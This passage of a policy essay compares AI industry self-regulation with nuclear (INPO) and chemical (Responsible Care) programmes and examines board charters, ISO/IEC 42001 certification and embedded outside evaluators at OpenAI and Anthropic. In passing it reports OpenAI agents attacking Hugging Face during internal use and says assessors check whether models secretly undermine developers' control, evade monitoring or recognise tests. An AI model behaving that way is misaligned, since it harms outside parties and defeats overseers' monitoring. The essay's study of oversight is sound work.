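Both companies have a commercial interest in which measure is chosen. A limit on loss most restricts the company that is best at pretraining, while a limit on overall capability most restricts the one with the best finished model. So they could disagree about the measure even if both sincerely wanted a limit.

The ways of adopting limits also differ legally. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as something companies could do "individually", each committing itself to the same limits. Competition law generally lets a company restrain itself but is much stricter about pacts between rivals. If several companies announced matching limits after discussing them, a court might still infer an agreement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's request for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own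 successors. Companies could obey such a law without making an agreement with each other.

### Do the members only approve what they already do?

Critics of industry-only bodies object that the companies write standards they already meet. The Forum's structure gives them good reason to worry, because its members fund it and supervise its director. To adopt a standard that one member failed, the Forum would have to overcome the objections of a company that helps fund its work.

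The scores of the twelve safety frameworks suggest that the charge is partly right. A company that adopted every good practice found in at least one of the frameworks would have scored 52%, compared with 35% for the best actual framework. The Forum could therefore improve every member's framework just by getting members to copy each other. The remaining 48% would require practices that none of the companies had adopted, and a body that collects its members' existing practices is unlikely to produce them.

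The usual reply is that only the developers know enough to write the standards. They have the unreleased models, the failed tests and the records of attacks, and their staff often invented the testing methods. An outsider who has never tried to measure whether a model can hack into a network might set a rule that is too easy to meet or impossible to apply.

Companies can give outsiders access to much of this knowledge, though. In October 2026 the research group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's researchers could study the evidence without working for Anthropic, but they could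 not show it to everyone else, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

Anthropic intends to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the evaluators will verify its safety practices and report incidents. People with that experience could help write standards, and they would have no product to sell.

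Knowing how a model works also does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger the public should accept. Developers are well placed to design a test of whether a model can break into a water utility. But the utility's customers have at least as good a claim to decide how many successes in twenty attempts are too many, because their safety is at stake. OpenAI accepts a version of this point, since it says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

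Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

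The comparison with FINRA overstates the planned authority's powers as described so far. Most American brokers must belong to FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The planned authority would have no government oversight, and the companies have not said how it would enforce anything. The companies had wanted federal involvement, but the White House plan stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that it stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first.

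Some people in the industry fear that the authority would keep out competitors, especially developers who let anyone download their models. There is a precedent for this too. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of an American fire safety association with supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading steel company was not immune from an antitrust suit.

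The planners have considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, as scientific advisers, though they may not have approached either. Both know enough to recognise a weak test, but if they could only advise, the companies would still decide what counts as a pass. A better arrangement would let the developers propose the tests and give outsiders a majority of the votes on the pass marks.

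## Standards bodies in the nuclear and chemical industries

American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care ten years later. In each case, a disaster had turned the public against the industry. INPO sends inspectors into every nuclear plant in the country and grades what they find. Responsible Care relied mainly on companies to assess themselves and did not require outside certification until 2005.

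Nuclear plants have become safer since 1979, but nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Responsible Care is easier to judge because many chemical companies never joined. Researchers found that members did no better than nonmembers at cutting pollution, and may have done worse, although they seem to have had fewer accidents.

### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict government rules and said that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months after the commission reported, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a nonprofit. It now has about 300 staff and 60 more people on loan from the industry. Utilities pay for its services and their chief executives make up its board,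 according to INPO executive Jeff Place in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's members also fund and oversee it, but INPO examines its members far more closely. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while looking for ways to make oil drilling safer. At the time, a team of about twenty people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection.

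The INPO team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and one or two more weeks writing and reviewing its report. Inspectors watched operators work in a simulator and, where possible, saw the plant start up or shut down. They also looked at whether staff learned from earlier mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. The plant had to say how it would fix each problem, and INPO passed on useful lessons to other plants without naming the site.

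INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, and each utility paid according to how many reactors it owned.

### Grades, insurance and the regulator

INPO gave every site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

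The public never saw the grades, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited did. The utilities jointly own this company, which covers damage to their plants. It charged lower premiums to sites with top grades and required plants to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight. According to the oil spill commission, no utility had ever left INPO. If one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending that utility's cover.

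Utilities also share the cost of harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of other reactors have to contribute. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that Three Mile Island made utilities realise what they had agreed to.

INPO's strongest support comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO usually keeps its findings confidential, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at a plant. INPO also runs the accreditation of utilities' training programmes, and the NRC checks each year that the process meets its rules. Three of the five people who decide whether to renew a programme's accreditation must come from outside the utilities.

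INPO earned much of its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, they returned for more inspections and wrote to its managers. Their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. The company then submitted a recovery plan, which a panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

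INPO could not have closed Peach Bottom by itself, and the NRC benefited from the years INPO's inspectors had spent documenting the plant's problems. This cooperation partly answers the complaint that an industry-funded inspector will be too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists has still criticised both organisations for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can judge the companies that fund it impartially.

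### How much credit does INPO deserve?

The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which he conducted well over a hundred interviews. Rees described safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change. The title refers to the utilities, since an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

Rees also identified circumstances that helped. There were few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to punish a utility that ignored its peers. Interviews are good for learning how this pressure worked, but less good for measuring how many accidents it prevented.

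The oil spill commission reported that the nuclear industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in INPO's early years and had cut its collective radiation accident rate by a factor of six since the 1980s. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the 95 operating U.S. reactors in its best category.

It is hard to know what would have happened without INPO, because there is no group of similar plants outside it. The NRC's 2007 *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the operators of American nuclear plants had been members continuously. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes how the NRC was also revising its own safety policy after Three Mile Island, so INPO and the NRC's changes began to influence plants at about the same time. Serious accidents are so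 rare that several decades without another one would be weak evidence that INPO worked, even if nothing else had changed.

Utilities also had commercial reasons to improve. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Research at MIT in 1998 modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Safer operation was often more profitable, which made INPO's advice easier to accept. Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit for the industry's progress.

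Peach Bottom is better evidence of INPO's influence than the national averages, because the record shows that INPO's inspectors found problems, the company resisted, and executives lost their jobs. The case shows that INPO could affect a company that was unwilling to change, but not how much safer the average plant became.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. The industry needed better publicity as well as better safety, since the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

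Every member of the association had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies had to adopt but not what results they had to achieve. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

Members sent the association a yearly assessment of their own progress, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's directors called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

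Companies did not always keep even simple promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that members had agreed to make public, and only about one in ten answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the required information (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

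### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which factories report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. There were 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its line of business:

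relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They standardised the result to compare facilities in different lines of business. A positive score meant a facility was dirtier than its peers, and a falling score meant it was improving faster than its peers.

Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members in 1990. Afterwards, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. King and Lenox also found that, for total emissions, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about eleven percentage points after 1990, while the average member's rose by about two.

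When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they did not conclude that joining made companies pollute more. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

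They argue that the results were poor because the programme gave companies a "smoke screen". A dirty company could join to look respectable, since outsiders could not tell it apart from a member that had worked hard to clean up. Once inside, it had less reason to spend money on cleaning up itself. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls these problems adverse selection and moral hazard. Economists also use these terms for insurance customers who hide their risks or become careless once they have cover.

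Because companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, a simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead. A company that expects trouble cutting its emissions might join for protection, which would make the programme look responsible for a problem the company already had. In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this partly by looking at a company's other plants. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead a company to join, but it should not directly affect emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana. The researchers could use such pressures to estimate the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining.

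The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is less certain than it appears. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and usually found no significant difference, though some tests showed increases of 7 to 9%. The researchers had no data on each plant's output, so the draft used the number of employees as an imperfect substitute. The method also assumes that a company does not transfer cleaner technology between its plants. Both versions found that the programme did not reduce pollution on average, and King and Lenox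 had also found no benefit.

### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

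Companies have more reason to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people who live nearby. A programme that spreads good safety practices may work without much enforcement because companies want to adopt them anyway.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members from 1995 to 2010. They suggested that the programme might have helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

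### What outside certification changed

The industry said critics were judging an old version of the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The association approved outside certification for the whole programme in 2002, and certification became compulsory in 2005. Members had to finish their first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years.

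Many critics had wanted this reform, but two studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

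Certification may have had a benefit that these studies missed. Accidents are uncommon, so a modest improvement is hard to detect, and the studies covered only the first few years. But the certifiers checked companies' management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures while still emitting more than its competitors.

### Why the two programmes differed

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care |
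|---|---|---|
| Cost to other companies of one company's accident | Shared insurance costs, public hostility and possibly stricter rules | Mainly public hostility and stricter rules |
| Inspection | Experienced inspectors visit every site | Self-assessment, then reviews by other companies, then outside certification |
| Penalties | Grades shown to other chief executives, and higher premiums | Mostly informal pressure |
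| Expulsion | Could cost a plant its insurance | Loss of membership, but nobody had been expelled by 2000 |
| Public regulator | The NRC acts on serious findings and can close a plant | Regulators enforce the law but not the programme's codes |

King and Lenox suspected that INPO had succeeded because of its sanctions, and proposed that "informed outsiders" should impose them. A trade association knows its members well but may hesitate to punish them, and an outsider willing to do so may lack the knowledge to find violations. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that programmes need a way to write new rules as circumstances change.

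James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also credits the involvement of chief executives and an exclusive focus on nuclear safety. That focus let INPO criticise a utility without also lobbying for it, whereas the American Chemistry Council had to defend its members' wider interests as well.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to act, but it can also lead them to put protecting that reputation first. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed its new institution. Members benefited from that protection whether or not they had reduced their own emissions.

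### Would the nuclear model work for AI?

People have argued about whether INPO's methods would work in other industries. The oil spill commission thought that oil companies should set up a similar institute, because they had plenty of money and a disaster at one company hurt all of them. But it warned against copying INPO exactly, because nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling companies move around and keep changing their technology. Michael Bromwich, then the main American regulator of offshore drilling, expected companies to resist inspections that might reveal confidential technology to rivals. Oil executives would also need assurance that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

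AI companies have the same difficulties with secrecy and antitrust law, and they compete much more directly than utilities do. An engineer from one utility can inspect another's reactor without threatening its business, but an OpenAI employee who inspected an unreleased Google model might learn something very valuable. Companies would more readily accept permanent inspectors who worked for none of them, but would still want to limit what the inspectors published, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment.

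AI developers also have weaker reasons to police each other, since they do not insure one another. Anthropic was still able to sell shares to the public four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A much worse incident could turn people against every developer, as Three Mile Island turned them against nuclear power, but it would be far better to have the inspections before that happened.

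The penalties would be hard to copy too. The Frontier Model Forum shares warnings but has no grades like INPO's, and a company that lost its membership could still release models. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no regulator to act on serious findings, so in that respect it would resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

It is not yet clear how far the nuclear model will extend to new companies in its own industry. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, Camacho reported. Another, Oklo, which has backing from Sam Altman, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework, which developed around large conventional reactors, before knowing how the NRC would oversee small ones.

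The NRC plans to inspect plants less. Its staff have proposed more efficient inspections, partly because of a presidential order to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The agency's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO may well be able to fill some of the gap. But if Rees was right that utilities listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, a weaker NRC could weaken INPO too.

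## How a company's board can tie itself to an outside standard

A best-practice body can publish excellent advice that has no effect on what AI companies release. Nuclear plants listen to INPO partly because they could lose their insurance and face the regulator if they ignored it. An AI company's board can create some of this pressure itself by writing an outside standard into its oversight body's rules and letting outsiders check whether the company follows it.

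*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that such a board could check its company's compliance with standards, commission a third-party audit, or even delay a release. It also warns that a part-time board may lack the time and expertise for this work, and that other teams may become less careful if they rely on the board.

### Six steps from advice to a release

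Suppose a best-practice body recommends that companies finish testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and have outsiders review the results, before releasing it. Six things have to happen before this advice can reliably change a decision, and someone can prevent each of them.

| Step | Who can break it | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| The company joins the body that gives the advice | Executives, by leaving or never joining | Anthropic is not on the Partnership on AI's 2025 partner list |
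| The board writes the advice into the oversight body's charter | Directors, by refusing or by changing the charter later | OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before an important change to its committee's authority, but the committee has no known duty to apply an outside standard |
| The company must comply or explain | Executives, by giving a vague explanation | Meta must respond publicly to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations |
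| Outsiders check compliance | The company, by giving them too little time or access | METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 |
| Someone publishes the result | Managers and lawyers, by delaying or redacting it | Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report |
| Failure has a consequence | The oversight body, by accepting a poor excuse | OpenAI's committee can halt a release, though it need not do so when an assessor finds a fault |

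A duty to comply or explain requires a company to either follow a rule or say publicly why it has not. The idea became well known in Britain after the Cadbury Report of 1992, which set out a code of good governance for listed companies. It suits AI because a rigid rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, a small update to a music generator probably doesn't need weeks of outside review.

The weakness of this approach is that a company can give an empty explanation. British shareholders who dislike an explanation can vote against the directors. At Anthropic, the founders control the general vote, so the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a more important audience than shareholders. At OpenAI, the important audience would be the nonprofit's board and the two attorneys general.

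### The testing rule in practice

The release of o3 in April 2025 shows how much would depend on the rule's wording. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with independent groups, including METR and Apollo Research, and had given them early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

But METR said it had done its evaluation "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. OpenAI would have complied with a loose reading of the rule, because outsiders did test the model, but not with a strict one, because METR thought there was more to find.

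The charter should therefore say who decides when a test is finished. It could require the reviewers to state in writing whether they had enough time and access, and treat the review as incomplete until they do. The charter also needs to define what counts as a release, because Microsoft's test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India was small enough that someone could have argued it wasn't one.

This rule would have made a difference in the earlier hypothetical case of a model that broke into a simulated water utility. The reviewers could not have confirmed that the tests were complete, because nobody had tested the new filter against determined users. The committee would have had to delay the launch or publicly explain why it was releasing the model anyway, and few directors would want to sign such an explanation.

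Outsiders with better access still may not be free to report what they find. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. A board could guard against such filtering by having reviewers send it their full report first.

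Outsiders don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that involved neither company. Such tests usually come too late for this rule, because the developer has already released the model.

A review just before release may also come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. A model can do serious harm while staff are using it internally, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A careful board would apply the rule when the company first uses a powerful model internally, and again before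 release.

### What experts wanted in 2023

The basic idea of outside review was already popular in 2023. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the laboratories should do. They received 51 responses, a rate of 55%. Of those who rated them, 98% agreed at least somewhat with each of these five practices:

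- assessing risks before deployment
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning third-party audits of models
- restricting unsafe uses
- red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses

About one respondent in six disagreed with the statement that laboratories should avoid sudden jumps in capability, more than disagreed with any other statement. OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits with a related aim in November 2026.

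Such high agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose whom to invite, and people who worry about AI risk were probably more likely to reply. Respondents could also easily support "third-party model audits" without saying what the auditors may see, how long they have or what they can publish. Companies and assessors are now arguing about these details.

The leading developers have since adopted most of the five. Their safety frameworks provide for risk assessments and capability tests, and the companies employ red teams and restrict dangerous uses of their models. They have made less progress on third-party audits. Google and OpenAI have let outsiders test important models, but a test of one model under a confidentiality agreement is much narrower than an audit of how the company makes its decisions.

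### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can already have a certification firm check its AI management system against the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, assigned responsibilities, records and reviews that an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI.

The company first decides which products and activities the system covers. It then writes an AI policy, assesses risks and possible effects on people, and compares its safeguards with a list of 38 controls. It may leave out controls that do not apply but must justify each omission, a form of "comply or explain". It must also carry out internal audits and have senior managers review how the system is working.

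The outside auditor usually starts by reviewing the company's documents. In a second stage, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what it promised in those documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate covering several of its AI services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Google Cloud has also obtained certification, as has Microsoft for Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI says only that the standard informs its approach.

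None of these certificates shows that a model is safe, because the standard has no pass mark for models. In the water utility case, the auditor would look for evidence that staff had assessed the risk and that the right person had approved the decision, but would not normally repeat the test. The company could keep its certificate even with six successful attacks in twenty, if its own procedure allowed the chief executive to accept that result.

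A certificate's scope can also exclude the riskiest work. A certificate for a cloud service does not cover how the company contains experimental models, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is another reason for caution, because researchers found no discernible effect on emissions when companies had to certify their management systems.

Certification is still worth having because it makes a company keep records and name the people responsible for each risk. An outside assessor who later investigates a model will need those records and names.

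### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company, where they can see much more than they could through a public product. On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar promise. Two months after Altman's statement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot.

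*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what most of the evaluators will do, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
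| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

Depending on their task, the assessors can use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. This is far more than outsiders usually see, but less than an employee sees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages on Slack.

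If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This could discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

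By early December, Apollo was also complaining about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had planned to investigate four questions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as running from training to internal use. If Apollo can examine only part of one training run, it may be unable to tell whether a model misbehaved later.

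The most detailed published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce raises disagreements with its contact at OpenAI and can then escalate them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go to the committee directly. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

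OpenAI's rules provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures by assessors and for cooling-off periods, which normally stop people from moving straight between an auditor and the company it audits. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, after checking for security risks and conflicts. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see valuable secrets, but OpenAI could use it to exclude a demanding assessor. It could reduce that risk by giving the committee written reasons for every rejection.

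Goodfire has a more unusual potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire may find it awkward to criticise a client that could buy it, though turning down that much money also suggests that it values its independence. Since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, Goodfire is closer to a specialist contractor than an auditor.

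Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, because the public learned about the Hugging Face attack only after models in internal tests had caused harm outside the company. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

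Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company broke its own rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

The most promising term is that the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so directors who can stop a release will see evidence that did not come from management. But Transluce does not mention any duty on the committee to respond. OpenAI could add one by requiring the committee to tell the assessor in writing, within thirty days, what it will change and why it rejects any recommendation.

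### Anthropic's evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, including to how it trains its models. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying this out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

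| | OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Set separately for each task | Described as like an employee's |
| Duration | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment |
| Redactions | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out | Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
| What assessors may disclose about limits | Whether redactions or refused access affected their conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

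METR used its right to disclose redactions in its November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust. METR added that its researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR.

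He is right that METR lacks a government supervisor's authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement and a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The charge that METR is too close to the company is harder to settle. METR's November report alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation, so METR was willing to publish something uncomfortable. But a finding that Anthropic's AI greatly speeds up research could also impress investors, so a report that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety commitments would be a better test of METR's independence.

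### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Apollo Research wants assessments to work rather like financial audits, in which a company makes statements and an auditor checks them. Under its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a developer would publish specific safety claims and the evaluators would try to verify or disprove each one. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. OpenAI had already described outside assessments in similar terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

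Specific claims help a board because directors can decide in advance what will happen if one fails. For instance, they might rule that staff must stop using a model internally if an assessor finds that it has evaded monitoring. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings no weight, which is a risk without a rule like this. The main danger is that a developer will make only claims it expects to pass assessment, so assessors should be able to add their own.

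METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated on a regular schedule. The participating companies provided their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored those models. They also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. A company could reasonably combine regular reviews, which can catch problems between launches, with a review before each release, which gives the board a clear moment to intervene.

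A board could now adopt AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI. If a company's charter required AEF-1 for every outside review, evaluators would not have to negotiate the basic terms each time.

### Public scorecards

Outsiders can also grade companies on what they publish, without needing permission. The comparison of twelve safety frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's survey are examples, though the survey relies on companies' own answers. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores how open AI developers are, gave OpenAI zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* on disclosure of how it acquires training data. OpenAI had listed broad sources, such as public information and material from partners.

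The *OpenAI Report Card* finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Anyone can check how far the two boards overlap, but the judgement about intent comes from campaigners who opposed the arrangement.

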